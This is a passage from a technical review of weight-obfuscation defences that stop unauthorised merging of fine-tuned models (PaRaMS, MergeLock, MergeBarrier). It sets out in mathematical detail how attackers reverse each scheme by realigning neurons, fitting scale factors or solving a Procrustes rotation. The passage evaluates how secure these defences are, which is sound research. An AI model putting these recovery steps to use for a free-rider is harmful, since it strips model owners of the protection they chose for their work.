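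PaRaMS scales the weights in the attention heads by random numbers instead of optimised ones. For each head, the owner draws two diagonal matrices $A$ and $B$, with entries sampled uniformly from a chosen range. Each entry of $A$ multiplies one column of the query matrix and divides the matching column of the key matrix, and $B$ does the same to the value and output weights. In tests by Wang and colleagues on a scene-recognition model, PaRaMS left the query and key weights at an average distance of 20.1 from the anchor, compared with 0.3 after fine-tuning alone.

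The owner needs little computing power for any of this. Wei and colleagues report times of 57 seconds for ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer from the CLIP family, and 173 seconds for the larger ViT-L/14.

### How well it blocks ordinary merging

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on seven image tasks and merged the models in pairs by task arithmetic, with $\lambda = 0.8$. Merging an unprotected model that recognises 196 types of car with one that recognises 45 types of satellite scene gave 70.29% accuracy on cars and 94.24% on scenes. When the car model was protected, the scores were 0.51% and 2.13%, about what random guessing would give. In every pair, accuracy on both tasks fell by at least 65 percentage points, so an attacker who merges a protected model with their own also loses their own model's abilities in the merged model.

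The effect persisted for values of $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.8, for merges of up to seven models, and for four merging algorithms, each with and without DARE, which randomly drops part of the task vectors. Either half of PaRaMS, shuffling or scaling, was enough by itself, so an attacker has to undo both. With a protected car model based on ViT-L/14, average merged accuracy was 5.90% with shuffling alone, 10.92% with scaling alone and 4.99% with both.

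For text, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 to classify emotions and tweets, and merged each classifier with a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions. They did this once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The merged models' classification accuracy was:

| Training and task | Unprotected | Protected |
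|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, emotions | 97.6% | 21.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, tweets | 95.3% | 35.8% |
| LoRA, emotions | 96.1% | 52.7% |
| LoRA, tweets | 95.2% | 61.2% |

A LoRA adapter adds the product $GH$ of two thin matrices to a pretrained weight matrix. It has no hidden neurons to shuffle, so only the scaling applies, and Wei and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to this. Another likely reason is that the pretrained weights stay intact, so a spoiled merge keeps the base model's abilities.

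The adapter version also has a simpler flaw. If the scaling sits between the two factors, as the paper's description implies, the owner publishes $GA$ and $A^{-1}H$, whose product is still $GH$. An attacker who multiplies the factors before merging recovers the original update exactly, without the anchor or a search. The protection can work only against merging methods that combine the factors separately, as the one in this test did.

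The published algorithm would not exactly preserve the output of a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 unless the owner made the scaling factors equal within each rotated pair of coordinates. The model uses rotary position embeddings, so a scaling between query and key cancels only if both coordinates of a pair have the same factor, but the algorithm draws every factor independently.

### Reversing the assignment

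Wei and colleagues then imagined a free-rider who knows how PaRaMS works. Write $W_1^p = PW_1$ and $W_2^p = W_2P^\top$ for the published weights. The attacker looks for the reordering $P'$ that brings them as close as possible to the anchor:

$$\min_{P'}\; \|\bar W_1 - P'W_1^p\|^2 + \|\bar W_2 - W_2^pP'^\top\|^2 .$$

The attacker solves the owner's problem with the sign reversed. The attacker's score matrix is $SP^\top$, so the total to maximise is $\langle P'P, S\rangle$. Since $P'P$ can be any ordering whatever $P$ was, the owner's choice has no effect on the result, as with the secret rotations in the previous section. If the unprotected neurons were already in their best order, as fine-tuned neurons nearly always are, the solution is $P' = P^{-1}$ and the attacker recovers the block exactly. In the example, solving the assignment again gives a total of 40, and the squared distance falls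 from 33 to 3.

The distance affects how badly a plain average fails, but maximising it does not keep the ordering secret, because anyone who has the anchor can tell a right ordering from a wrong one by measuring distances. A shuffle at a distance of 31 would have been just as easy to undo as the one at 33.

If anything, the maximisation makes the ordering easier to guess. A random shuffle of $n$ neurons could produce any of $n!$ orderings, but the farthest ordering depends on the fine-tuned weights. These are almost the same as the public weights, so an attacker could narrow down the ordering before seeing the protected model. In the example, scoring the anchor's neurons against each other leaves only two of the six orderings tied for farthest, and PaRaMS uses one of them. The attacker doesn't need this shortcut because solving the assignment problem already recovers the ordering.

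### Recovering the scale factors

For the attention heads, Wei and colleagues have the attacker fit a diagonal matrix that brings the protected query weights back to the anchor. A diagonal matrix scales each column separately, so the fit splits into one small problem per column. Let $\bar q$ be a column of the anchor's query matrix, $q$ the fine-tuned column and $q^p = aq$ the published one, where $a$ is the secret factor. The number $c$ that minimises $\|\bar q - cq^p\|^2$ is

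$$c = \frac{\langle q^p,\bar q\rangle}{\|q^p\|^2} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{\langle q,\bar q\rangle}{\|q\|^2} .$$

Multiplying the published column by $c$ cancels the secret $a$ and gives $rq$, where $r = \langle q,\bar q\rangle/\|q\|^2$. The remaining factor $r$ depends only on the fine-tuning and is close to 1 when the fine-tuning was slight.

Suppose $\bar q = (3,4)$, fine-tuning changed it to $q = (3.1,4)$, and the owner multiplied $q$ by 5 to publish $(15.5,20)$. The attacker gets $c \approx 0.198$ instead of the exact inverse, 0.2. The recovered column is about $(3.06,3.95)$, which is 1.2% too short.

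This error does not change what the head computes. The owner divided the matching key column by $a$, so the attacker divides it by $c$. (The paper prints a transpose here but must mean the inverse, since a diagonal matrix is its own transpose.) The query column is then too small by the factor $r$ and the key column too large by the same factor, so the two errors cancel in the attention scores. The same procedure recovers the value and output weights.

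Diagonal scaling is about the easiest transformation to undo in an attention head, because it multiplies each column by only one unknown number, which the attacker can estimate from hundreds of weights.

### The SVHN test and the random zeros

Wei and colleagues tested the attack by merging a ViT-B/32 model for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with models for their six other tasks at $\lambda = 0.3$. They also tried a variant of PaRaMS that sets a random 10% of the released weights to zero.

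| Released model | Merged without the attack | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.13% | – |
| PaRaMS | 7.12% | 80.32% |
| PaRaMS with 10% zeros | 7.01% | 64.35% |

The recovery fraction, the share of the accuracy lost to the protection that the attack restores, is 95% for plain PaRaMS and 74% for the variant with zeros. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a single protected model, and the paper doesn't specify which tasks each accuracy covers.

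The zeros change the model's function, so the protected model is no longer equivalent to the original. Its accuracy on SVHN when used by itself fell from 97.46% to 96.33%. Wei and colleagues consider this a minor sacrifice for a much stronger defence.

Random zeros make matching harder because they add differences beyond those from fine-tuning. Without them, a neuron and its public counterpart point in almost the same direction. Setting a random tenth of the neuron's weights to zero removes about a tenth of its squared length, so the cosine between the two falls to about $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, an angle of 18 degrees. The neuron's scores with all the other candidates also shift, by amounts that depend on which weights were zeroed. Two neurons with similar weights can then each be matched to the other's counterpart, and even a perfect match does not restore the zeroed weights.

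Failed matching may not explain most of the drop to 64.35%, though. A cosine of 0.95 is still far above that of the next closest public column, which was only about 0.2 in the on-device models that Wang, Dong and colleagues measured for *Game of Arrows*. The scale factors should also still be recoverable, because a zeroed weight drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of $c$. The zeros may instead cause the drop directly. After alignment, a weight that should be near its public value $\bar w$ is zero, so the task vector has an entry of $-\bar w$ there. That is far larger than a normal change from fine-tuning, and task arithmetic adds a share of it to the merged model. Separating the two effects would require merging a model that has the zeros but neither the shuffling nor the scaling, and the paper includes no such test.

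An attacker could repair direct damage, because trained weights are almost never exactly zero and the deleted ones are easy to find. Once the neurons are back in order, the attacker can copy the anchor's values into the gaps, which sets the task vector to zero at those positions. This removes only a tenth of the task vector, and DARE, which Wei and colleagues used in their merging tests, often works well after dropping 90% of it and enlarging the rest. Wei and colleagues did not test this repair. Guo and colleagues later reached a recovery fraction of 96% against the variant with zeros, using their Anchor-Guided Attack without the repair. The 64.35% therefore probably reflects the limits of the first attack more than the strength of the defence.

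### Confirmation by two other groups

Later in 2025, two groups with rival defences attacked PaRaMS as a baseline. Wang and colleagues, who developed MergeLock, fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on eight image tasks and merged the models in pairs. They aligned the protected models with the Hungarian algorithm, as in the original attack. For the model trained on SUN397, a large set of scene photographs, merged accuracy averaged over the seven partners was 78.1% without protection, 5.9% with PaRaMS and 77.8% after alignment. (Each pair's accuracy appears to be an average over the two tasks.) Alignment therefore recovered more than 99% of the lost accuracy.

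The other seven tasks gave the same result. Average accuracy after alignment was never more than 0.3 percentage points below the unprotected figure, and for SVHN both were 88.9%. The attack did somewhat better than in the original test, perhaps because each merge involved only two models.

Li and colleagues extended the evidence to a much larger language model. They took three public models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2-13B, for following instructions, mathematics and writing code. They protected one at a time with PaRaMS, decoded it using the base model, and merged it with the others. When they merged all three by task arithmetic, the results on the protected model's task were:

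| Protected task | Unprotected | PaRaMS, decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 30.81 | 30.47 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 59.82 | 59.18 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 33.80 | 33.10 |

In Li and colleagues' results, an attacker who decodes the protected models usually ends up with about the same scores as without the protection. Across all merging methods, the decoded models kept about 98.5% of the unprotected average. The one large exception was the code score when the instruction and code models were merged with a method called TIES, which was 7.5 after decoding, compared with 18.0 without protection. Li and colleagues report no scores for PaRaMS before decoding, so the fraction of performance recovered can't be calculated from their table.

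Their decoding procedure is cruder than the assignment solution. For each column of the protected first-layer matrix, Li and colleagues pick the public column at the smallest distance:

$$P(i) = \arg\min_j \|W_1^p[:,i] - \bar W_1[:,j]\| .$$

This method requires each column to hold the weights of one hidden neuron, which are in the rows in the notation used above. It ignores the second layer and does not require a one-to-one match, so it can match two protected neurons to the same public neuron, in which case the result is not a permutation. If all the matches are different, they are also the best one-to-one assignment for first-layer distance, because every neuron already has its closest partner. Collisions should be rare because fine-tuned neurons stay very close to their public versions. The method is also faster than the Hungarian algorithm, since it needs only about $n^2$ comparisons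 for $n$ neurons. In the three-neuron example, taking the smallest distance finds the right partner for every neuron, whereas taking the highest score did not.

For the attention heads, Li and colleagues divide each protected weight by the anchor's corresponding public weight and take the median ratio as the scale factor. Fine-tuning can make some ratios extreme where the public weight is close to zero, but a few extreme values have little effect on the median. The least-squares fit limits the same problem by giving small weights little influence. When a whole column shares one factor, either method should come close to the true value.

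Both groups had a reason to make PaRaMS look weak, because they wanted to show that their own defence was better. But their results agree with those of Wei and colleagues, who had the opposite incentive.

### How much the authors' reply is worth

Wei and colleagues argue that the attack "does not necessarily mean that PaRaMS is meaningless", because a free-rider must know the method and solve optimisation problems.

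An attacker can easily learn the method, because the paper is public and Wei and colleagues have put their code on GitHub. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key, and here the attacker can compute the key from the anchor and the published weights. A distance of 20 from the anchor also makes it obvious that a model is protected, since fine-tuning produces a distance of 0.3.

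The optimisation is no great obstacle either, even for a free-rider who lacks the compute to train a model. The attacker solves an assignment problem of the same size as the owner's, plus one division per column of the attention weights. The owner's procedure takes 57 seconds on ViT-B/32, so the attack should take about as long. Wei and colleagues put fine-tuning the same model from scratch at 2.57 hours, about 160 times as long.

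The reply does hold for people who run a standard merging tool and give up when the result is useless. PaRaMS stops them with almost no downside for the owner, and without the random zeros it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

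## September 2025: MergeLock and the rotation attack that failed

The secret in a PaRaMS attention head is easy to recover because each column hides only one unknown number. In September 2025 Wang and colleagues released MergeLock, which replaces those single numbers with a full secret matrix. They tested it against a data-free attack that recovered very little, and concluded that recovery is infeasible "without data or significant computation". But the attack searched only for rotations, so it could not undo MergeLock's secret matrices, which are not rotations.

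### A secret matrix in every head

For each attention head in each layer, the owner draws two random invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ and inserts them as the background section described. The published query and key weights are $W_Q^p = W_QA$ and $W_K^p = W_KA^{-\top}$, and the value and output weights are $W_VB$ and $B^{-1}W_O$. MergeLock does not change the two-layer blocks.

The owner builds each secret matrix as a product,

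$$A = R_{\mathrm{rand}}\,P\,D ,$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is a matrix of random numbers, $P$ a permutation and $D$ a diagonal scaling, and builds $B$ in the same way. Jang and colleagues describe this as a more expressive variant of PaRaMS, which uses only $D$ in its attention heads. The random factor makes most of the difference, because it mixes every column of the weights with every other. The permutation probably adds nothing. If the entries of $R_{\mathrm{rand}}$ are independent draws from one distribution, reordering its columns gives a matrix that the owner was equally likely to draw in the first place.

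A head in ViT-B/32 is 64 columns wide, so $A$ has 4,096 unknown entries, compared with 64 for PaRaMS. MergeLock also moves the weights much further from the anchor than PaRaMS does. For the SUN397 model, Wang and colleagues measured an average distance of 270.3 for the query and key weights and 114.9 for the value and output weights, compared with 20.1 and 9.6 for PaRaMS.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the owner could use the matrices as a secret key and share them with authorised users, who would multiply by the inverses to recover the original weights. For the image encoder of ViT-B/32, which has 144 heads, the key would contain about 1.2 million numbers. If the owner generated the matrices from a random seed, they could share just the seed instead. Anyone who unlocks the model has an ordinary mergeable copy, and MergeLock can't prevent them from passing it on.

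### Why attention and not the two-layer block

Without changing the output of a two-layer block, the owner can do little more than reorder its neurons, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily reverse a reordering. In attention, the owner can combine reordering, scaling and mixing. MergeLock uses nearly all of the available transformations, since *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, for almost all weights, only matrices like $A$ and $B$ and the reordering of whole heads leave the output of standard multi-head attention unchanged.

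Wang and colleagues also argue that attention has much the same structure in every transformer, while the two-layer blocks vary. Some models add gates to these blocks, and others send each token to a few blocks chosen from a large set.

But some models use rotary position embeddings, and in those a fully random $A$ would change what the model computes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that the owner can scale each pair of coordinates as well as rotate it, but this still leaves only 128 free numbers in a head of width 128, instead of 16,384. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) confirms that rotary embeddings don't affect the value and output weights, so the owner could still lock those. Wang and colleagues ran their tests on CLIP image models and on Flan-T5, a text model from Google, neither of which uses rotary embeddings.

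### The alignment test

For their attack, Wang and colleagues used the method that Zhang and colleagues had developed to improve ordinary merging. Write $\tilde W$ and $\tilde b$ for the weights and biases of the unprotected model that the attacker wants to merge with, treating biases as row vectors. The attacker looks for one matrix $R_1$ to apply to the protected head and another, $R_2$, to apply to the unprotected head, so that the two heads end up as close together as possible:

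$$\min_{R_1,R_2}\; \|W_Q^pR_1 - \tilde W_QR_2\|^2 + \|b_Q^pR_1 - \tilde b_QR_2\|^2 + \|W_K^pR_1 - \tilde W_KR_2\|^2 + \|b_K^pR_1 - \tilde b_KR_2\|^2 .$$

The objective is joint because the same $R_1$ must align both the query and the key weights. The attacker solves a second problem of the same form for the value and output weights.

Without a constraint, the problem has a useless solution. Setting $R_1 = R_2 = 0$ makes every term zero, which minimizes the objective but erases both heads. Requiring the matrices to be invertible does not help. With $R_1 = R_2 = \varepsilon I$, the objective is $\varepsilon^2$ times its starting value, so the attacker can make it as small as they like without improving the match.

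Wang and colleagues followed Zhang and colleagues in allowing only orthogonal matrices. These can't shrink anything, which rules out the useless solutions, and they leave the protected model's function unchanged.

The constraint also makes one of the two matrices unnecessary. Multiplying every difference by $R_2^\top$ doesn't change its norm, so the objective depends only on the product $R_1R_2^\top$, and the attacker can set $R_2 = I$. This leaves the orthogonal Procrustes problem from the section on weight matching. The attacker computes one singular value decomposition,

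$$(W_Q^p)^\top\tilde W_Q + (W_K^p)^\top\tilde W_K + (b_Q^p)^\top\tilde b_Q + (b_K^p)^\top\tilde b_K = U\Sigma V^\top ,$$

and the best rotation is $R_1 = UV^\top$.

The target here is the other fine-tuned model instead of the anchor, which should matter little because ordinary fine-tuned models are so close to the anchor. The description of the MergeLock test doesn't mention the optional step in which Zhang and colleagues rescale the query and key weights by a single number.

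### How little the attack recovered

Wang and colleagues protected one model at a time, merged it with each of seven partners, and repeated this for eight tasks. The eight tasks for Flan-T5 were language tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark. They also tried two other merging algorithms on ViT-B/32: TIES, which resolves conflicts between task vectors, and AdaMerging, which tunes the merging weights on unlabelled data. Averaged over all eight protected models, the merged accuracies were:

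| Model and merging method | Unprotected | MergeLock | MergeLock after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, task arithmetic | 85.1% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/32, TIES | 86.9% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| ViT-B/32, AdaMerging | 84.4% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| ViT-L/14, task arithmetic | 91.6% | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| Flan-T5, task arithmetic | 84.2% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The recovery fraction was below 7% in every setting. With AdaMerging it was slightly negative, because alignment lowered the average for six of the eight protected models. Flan-T5's score of zero is below chance, presumably because the model has to write its answer as text and, once ruined, doesn't produce a valid label.

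For the SUN397 model, average merged accuracy under task arithmetic across seven partner models was 78.1% without protection, 3.8% with MergeLock and 5.4% after alignment. The small gain from alignment came entirely from merging with the MNIST handwritten-digit model, where accuracy rose from 6.2% to 21.4%. Across the other six partners, average accuracy fell from about 3.5% to 2.8%.

MNIST accounts for most of the exceptions. Every protected ViT-B/32 model gained between 15 and 48 percentage points from alignment when its partner was the MNIST model. The protected model for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, gained the most, rising from 12.9% to 60.8%. When the MNIST model was protected and the SVHN model was its partner, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 51.8%. The unprotected pair scored 96.1%, so the attack recovered 58% of the lost accuracy in the first case and 46% in the second.

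These gains may not mean that the attacker recovered the protected skill. Each figure appears to be an average over the pair's two tasks, so the 21.4% for SUN397 and MNIST could be the average of 43% on MNIST's digits and zero on SUN397's scenes. In that case, the attacker got back only part of their own model's ability. MNIST is easy enough that a damaged network might still classify some digits correctly. In the pair with SVHN, both models read digits, so any remaining ability to read them could raise the scores on both tasks.

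The exceptions also depended on the model and the merging method. For the protected SVHN model merged with the MNIST model, the score rose only from 9.7% to 17.7% on the larger ViT-L/14, and it fell from 9.8% to 9.0% on ViT-B/32 with TIES.

Alignment also left the weights far from the anchor. For the SUN397 model, the average query-key distance from the anchor was 0.3 before protection, 270.3 after it and 237.5 after alignment. For the value and output weights, alignment reduced the distance from 114.9 to 101.8. The best rotations therefore removed only 11% to 12% of the distance that MergeLock had added.

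### Why no rotation could work

To recover the original weights, the attacker has to multiply the protected query weights $W_QA$ by $A^{-1}$ and the protected key weights $W_KA^{-\top}$ by $A^\top$. The test allowed only one matrix for both, which can work only if $A$ is orthogonal ($A^{-1} = A^\top$), and a random invertible matrix almost never is.

A small example shows how completely the method can fail. Let the original query and key matrices both be the identity, ignore fine-tuning, and let the secret be $A = \mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$. The owner publishes

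$$W_Q^p = \begin{pmatrix} 10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K^p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker adds the two products with the identity and gets

$$(W_Q^p)^\top I + (W_K^p)^\top I = \begin{pmatrix} 10.1&0\\0&10.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The decomposition has $U = V$, so the best rotation is the identity, which leaves the weights unchanged. The squared distance to the original weights stays at 163.62. If the attacker averages this head with an ordinary copy, the query-key product is about three times too large. The optional scaling step would not have helped either, because the best scaling factor in this example is 1.

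The query weights are too long in the first dimension and too short in the second, while the key weights have the opposite problem. The correct repair multiplies the query weights by $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ and the key weights by $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$. Rotations can't do this because they don't change lengths.

The same thing happens with any other secret. Every invertible matrix has a singular value decomposition $A = GSH^\top$, where $G$ and $H$ are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds positive stretch factors. Keep the original query and key matrices equal to the identity. The matrix that the attacker decomposes is then

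$$A^\top + A^{-1} = H(S + S^{-1})G^\top ,$$

so the best rotation is $HG^\top$, and the recovered query matrix is

$$AHG^\top = GSG^\top .$$

The attack has removed the rotation in $A$ but left all of the stretching. Real weight matrices are not the identity, so the two parts don't separate this neatly, but a rotation still can't undo a stretch. A $64\times64$ secret matrix has 4,096 degrees of freedom, 2,016 for the rotation and 2,080 for the stretch, so the attacker could adjust fewer than half as many numbers as are needed to define the secret.

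The stretching in a random matrix is also severe. If the random factor has independent, normally distributed entries, the largest stretch factor of a $64\times64$ matrix is typically a couple of hundred times the smallest, and the diagonal scaling normally widens the gap. By the formula in the background section, averaging a head with a copy stretched a hundredfold in one dimension multiplies that dimension's contribution to the attention scores by about 25. The stretching that remains after alignment is therefore more than enough to ruin a merge.

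### Testing a defence with the right tool

The experiment showed that rotations alone can't undo MergeLock. This is a much narrower result than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that undoing it is infeasible, because rotations are only a small part of the family of secret transformations MergeLock uses. The test of PaRaMS was harder because Wei and colleagues searched over permutations to undo its permutations and fitted diagonal matrices to undo its diagonal scalings, so the correct answer was always among the candidates.

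Wang and colleagues nevertheless report the aligned results for both defences side by side, as though the two had faced equally strong attacks. For the SUN397 model, merged accuracy after alignment was 77.8% under PaRaMS and 5.4% under MergeLock. These figures depend on both how strong each defence is and how well the attack suited it. The secret in the small example, $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, is diagonal, so an owner using PaRaMS could have drawn it. The rotation attack does nothing against it, while the column-by-column fit immediately finds the correct factors, 0.1 and 10. If the attackers had used only rotations against both defences, the attention half of PaRaMS would have looked secure too.

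Wang and colleagues argue that MergeLock should be stronger because its transformations are more complex than a diagonal scaling and so considerably harder to reverse "using purely mathematical methods". The attacker must estimate more, since each column of the inverse has 64 unknowns instead of one. But each column of a ViT-B/32 query matrix has 768 weights to compare with the anchor's, so the attacker still has twelve equations for every unknown.

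Dropping the restriction to rotations would not have been enough by itself. Once $R_2 = I$, the attacker could let $R_1$ be any matrix without getting the all-zero solution. A single $R_1$ would still have to equal both $A^{-1}$ and $A^\top$, however. A suitable attack has to allow different matrices for the query and key weights. In June 2026 Guo and colleagues fitted a separate unrestricted matrix to each set of weights and recovered nearly all of the merged accuracy. (Their supplement describes MergeLock's matrices as orthogonal, which can't be right, because the rotation attack would then have worked.)

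An attacker who tried only rotations would also know, without any data, that the attempt had failed and that another method was needed. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the query and key weights about 0.3 from the anchor, far less than the distance of 237.5 that remained after alignment.

Wang and colleagues did not test a cruder attack. MergeLock changes only the attention weights, so an attacker could replace those with the anchor's and merge the fine-tuning that remains in the other layers. How much of the protected skill survived would depend on how much of it the model had learned outside attention, but this attack needs no alignment and would have been a useful baseline.

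## November 2025: MergeBarrier and the claim that inversion is infeasible

MergeLock does not change the two-layer (feed-forward) blocks, because an owner who must preserve their output exactly can do little more than reorder the neurons. MergeBarrier, which Li and colleagues released in November 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, avoids this limit by allowing a tiny change in the output. It replaces part of each feed-forward block with a polynomial that computes almost the same thing. In the attention heads, it multiplies the query and key weights by an orthogonal matrix. Li and colleagues claim that recovering the original feed-forward weights is computationally infeasible because it requires solving an NP-hard problem. That argument fails at several points. An attacker can also largely avoid the problem, because most of the protection comes from the attention heads.

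### Flipping the strongest attention directions

For each head, the owner picks an orthogonal matrix $P$ and publishes $W_QP$ and $W_KP$. Since $PP^\top = I$, the product $W_QW_K^\top$ stays the same. MergeBarrier does not change the value and output weights.

Like Wei and colleagues with PaRaMS, Li and colleagues choose the transformation that moves the weights as far as possible. After some simplification, they maximise $\|W_Q(P-I)\|^2 + \|W_K(P-I)\|^2$, and they work out the solution for the query term alone. Write

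$$W_Q^\top W_Q = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1, s_2, \dots)\,U^\top .$$

The columns $u_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions, the eigen-directions, and $s_i = \|W_Qu_i\|^2$ measures how strongly the query weights act along each one. Expanding the square gives

$$\|W_QP - W_Q\|^2 = 2\sum_i s_i\,(1 - u_i^\top P u_i).$$

Since $u_i^\top Pu_i$ can't go below $-1$, the farthest choice is $P=-I$, which reverses every direction. Li and colleagues reject it because it would publish the real weights with only their signs changed. Instead they reverse the $k$ directions with the largest $s_i$ and leave the rest alone:

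$$P = I - 2\sum_{i \le k} u_iu_i^\top .$$

For example, let $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $W_K = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, and suppose the owner flips the first direction. The published matrices are then $\mathrm{diag}(-3,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(-2,1)$, whose product is still $\mathrm{diag}(6,1)$. If someone averages this head with an ordinary copy, both matrices become $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, and the strongest direction disappears from the attention scores. If we ignore fine-tuning, task arithmetic with scale $\lambda$ multiplies a flipped direction's contribution by $(1-2\lambda)^2$, which is 0.16 at $\lambda = 0.3$ and zero at $\lambda = 0.5$.

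The paper's experiments use LLaMA-2, which has rotary position embeddings, but these formulas leave them out. A flip along an arbitrary direction does not commute with the rotations, so unlike the rejected choice, $-I$, it would change what the model computes. Li and colleagues nevertheless report almost unchanged accuracy for their protected models, so their code may restrict $P$ in a way the paper does not describe.

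### Replacing weights with polynomial coefficients

The feed-forward half of MergeBarrier comes from TaylorMLP, which Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) designed for a different purpose in *Taylor Unswift*. They wanted to let developers release language models that people could try out on private data, but that hid their weights and ran too slowly for large-scale use.

Write $z = W_1x$ for the input to the hidden neurons, so that the block computes $W_2\,\sigma(z+b_1) + b_2$. A smooth function is close to its Taylor polynomial near a chosen point. The owner runs sample data through the model, records the smallest and largest input to each neuron $j$, and takes the midpoint $z_{0,j}$ as the point of expansion. With $t_j = z_{0,j} + b_{1,j}$, the neuron's output is approximately

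$$\sigma(z_j + b_{1,j}) \approx \sum_{n=0}^{N} \xi_j^{(n)}\,(z_j - z_{0,j})^n, \qquad \xi_j^{(n)} = \frac{\sigma^{(n)}(t_j)}{n!},$$

where $\sigma^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative. The owner multiplies these numbers into the second-layer weights and publishes the results,

$$C_n = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\xi^{(n)}),$$

in place of $W_2$ and $b_1$. A user needs $W_1$, $z_0$ and the matrices $C_n$ to run the block, so all of these are public.

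A merging tool can't average such a block with an ordinary one, because it contains several matrices where the ordinary block has one. The block also needs more computation. In Wang, Chuang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, a polynomial of order 4 matched the original model's average accuracy but took 4.3 times as long per token, and order 8 took 10.5 times as long. The delay was part of TaylorMLP's purpose. Li and colleagues expect little slowdown, since a computer can evaluate the terms in parallel, but they report no timings. Parallel evaluation wouldn't remove the need for extra memory. LLaMA-2-13B has about 2.8 billion second-layer weights, so order 4 would add at least 8.5 billion numbers to a model of 13 billion.

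### Results on LLaMA-2-13B

Li and colleagues protected the same three LLaMA-2-13B models on which they had decoded PaRaMS: WizardLM, WizardMath and a version trained on Code Alpaca. The protection hardly lowered the models' scores when they were used alone. The instruction score went from 45.59 to 45.53, the mathematics score went from 58.76 to 57.88, and the programming score stayed at 27.80.

They then merged the models in pairs and all together, using task arithmetic and TIES, each with and without DARE. As before, they protected one model at a time and scored the merged model on that model's task. Their attacker resets rewritten layers to the pretrained weights before merging, which discards the fine-tuning in those layers and keeps the rest. The MergeLock tests did not include this crude attack.

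Li and colleagues summarise the 36 scores for each defence as a multiple of MergeBarrier's average. The averages themselves follow from their published scores:

| Protection | Average merged score | Multiple of MergeBarrier's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 8.27 |
| PaRaMS, decoded | 39.7 | 8.15 |
| MergeBarrier, feed-forward part only | 35.1 | 7.19 |
| TaylorMLP | 35.0 | 7.17 |
| MergeBarrier, attention part only | 18.5 | 3.79 |
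| MergeBarrier, complete | 4.9 | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues take the two partial versions as evidence that a strong defence needs both halves, but the attention part alone removes 21.9 of the 40.3 points, while the feed-forward part alone removes only 5.3. The attacker loses little by resetting the rewritten layers, because the rest of the model retains most of what is needed for the merge.

The row for the feed-forward part alone also shows what an attacker would get by perfectly undoing the attention flips and resetting the other layers. The average would rise from 4.9 to 35.1, a recovery fraction of 85%, and the attacker would not have to solve the problem that the hardness argument covers.

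One weakness of the 4.9 baseline is that the merged model scored exactly zero in eleven of the 36 tests, and an attacker with such a result could leave the protected model out. The paper does not report how well the other models score without it, so it is unclear how much of any recovered score reflects the protected skill. The attacker in these tests seems to have reset only the feed-forward layers. Resetting the query and key weights as well would have removed every flip, but it would also have erased the fine-tuning in those two matrices.

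### Undoing the flips

Li and colleagues report no attempt to recover the orthogonal matrix, although much of MergeBarrier's protection depends on it. The Procrustes method of Zhang and colleagues was already available and suited the task, because it searches for a single rotation shared by the query and key weights, which is what MergeBarrier applies. The method failed against MergeLock because MergeLock's matrices also stretch the weights, but MergeBarrier's matrices do not.

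In the small example, the attacker compares the published weights with the anchor, here taken to equal the original weights, and computes

$$\begin{pmatrix} -3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -13&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best orthogonal matrix is therefore $\mathrm{diag}(-1,1)$, which reverses the flip. As shown in the section on weight matching, the result of this calculation does not depend on which orthogonal matrix the owner chose.

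MergeBarrier's particular choice is even weaker than a random rotation, though the paper does not consider this. Since $P$ only flips eigen-directions of $W_Q^\top W_Q$, it leaves that matrix unchanged:

$$(W_QP)^\top(W_QP) = P\,W_Q^\top W_Q\,P = W_Q^\top W_Q .$$

Anyone can therefore compute the original eigen-directions from the published query weights alone. Because the owner looks for the most damaging matrix, the only secret left is how many of the strongest directions were flipped, out of just 128 in a LLaMA-2-13B head. The attacker can find this number by checking, for each $u_i$, whether the published weights and the anchor send it in roughly opposite directions.

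This argument rests on the published formulas. A version of MergeBarrier restricted to suit rotary embeddings might choose its directions differently, but it would still be orthogonal, so the Procrustes attack would still apply. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues used a related least-squares attack on MergeBarrier's attention weights and recovered most of the merged accuracy.

### The argument for hardness

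For the feed-forward blocks, Li and colleagues offer a theoretical argument in place of an attack. An attacker who wants $W_2$ has to solve

$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\xi) = C$$

with both factors on the left unknown, so there are more unknowns than equations. The pretrained weights would narrow things down, but the Taylor remainder (the part of $\sigma$ that the polynomial leaves out) adds noise that blurs the relationship. Recovering weights from noisy linear equations is then an instance of Learning With Errors, or LWE, which Li and colleagues describe as NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly).

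LWE is a real and important problem in cryptography. Someone publishes a random matrix $M$ of integers and the vector

$$y = Ms + e \pmod q ,$$

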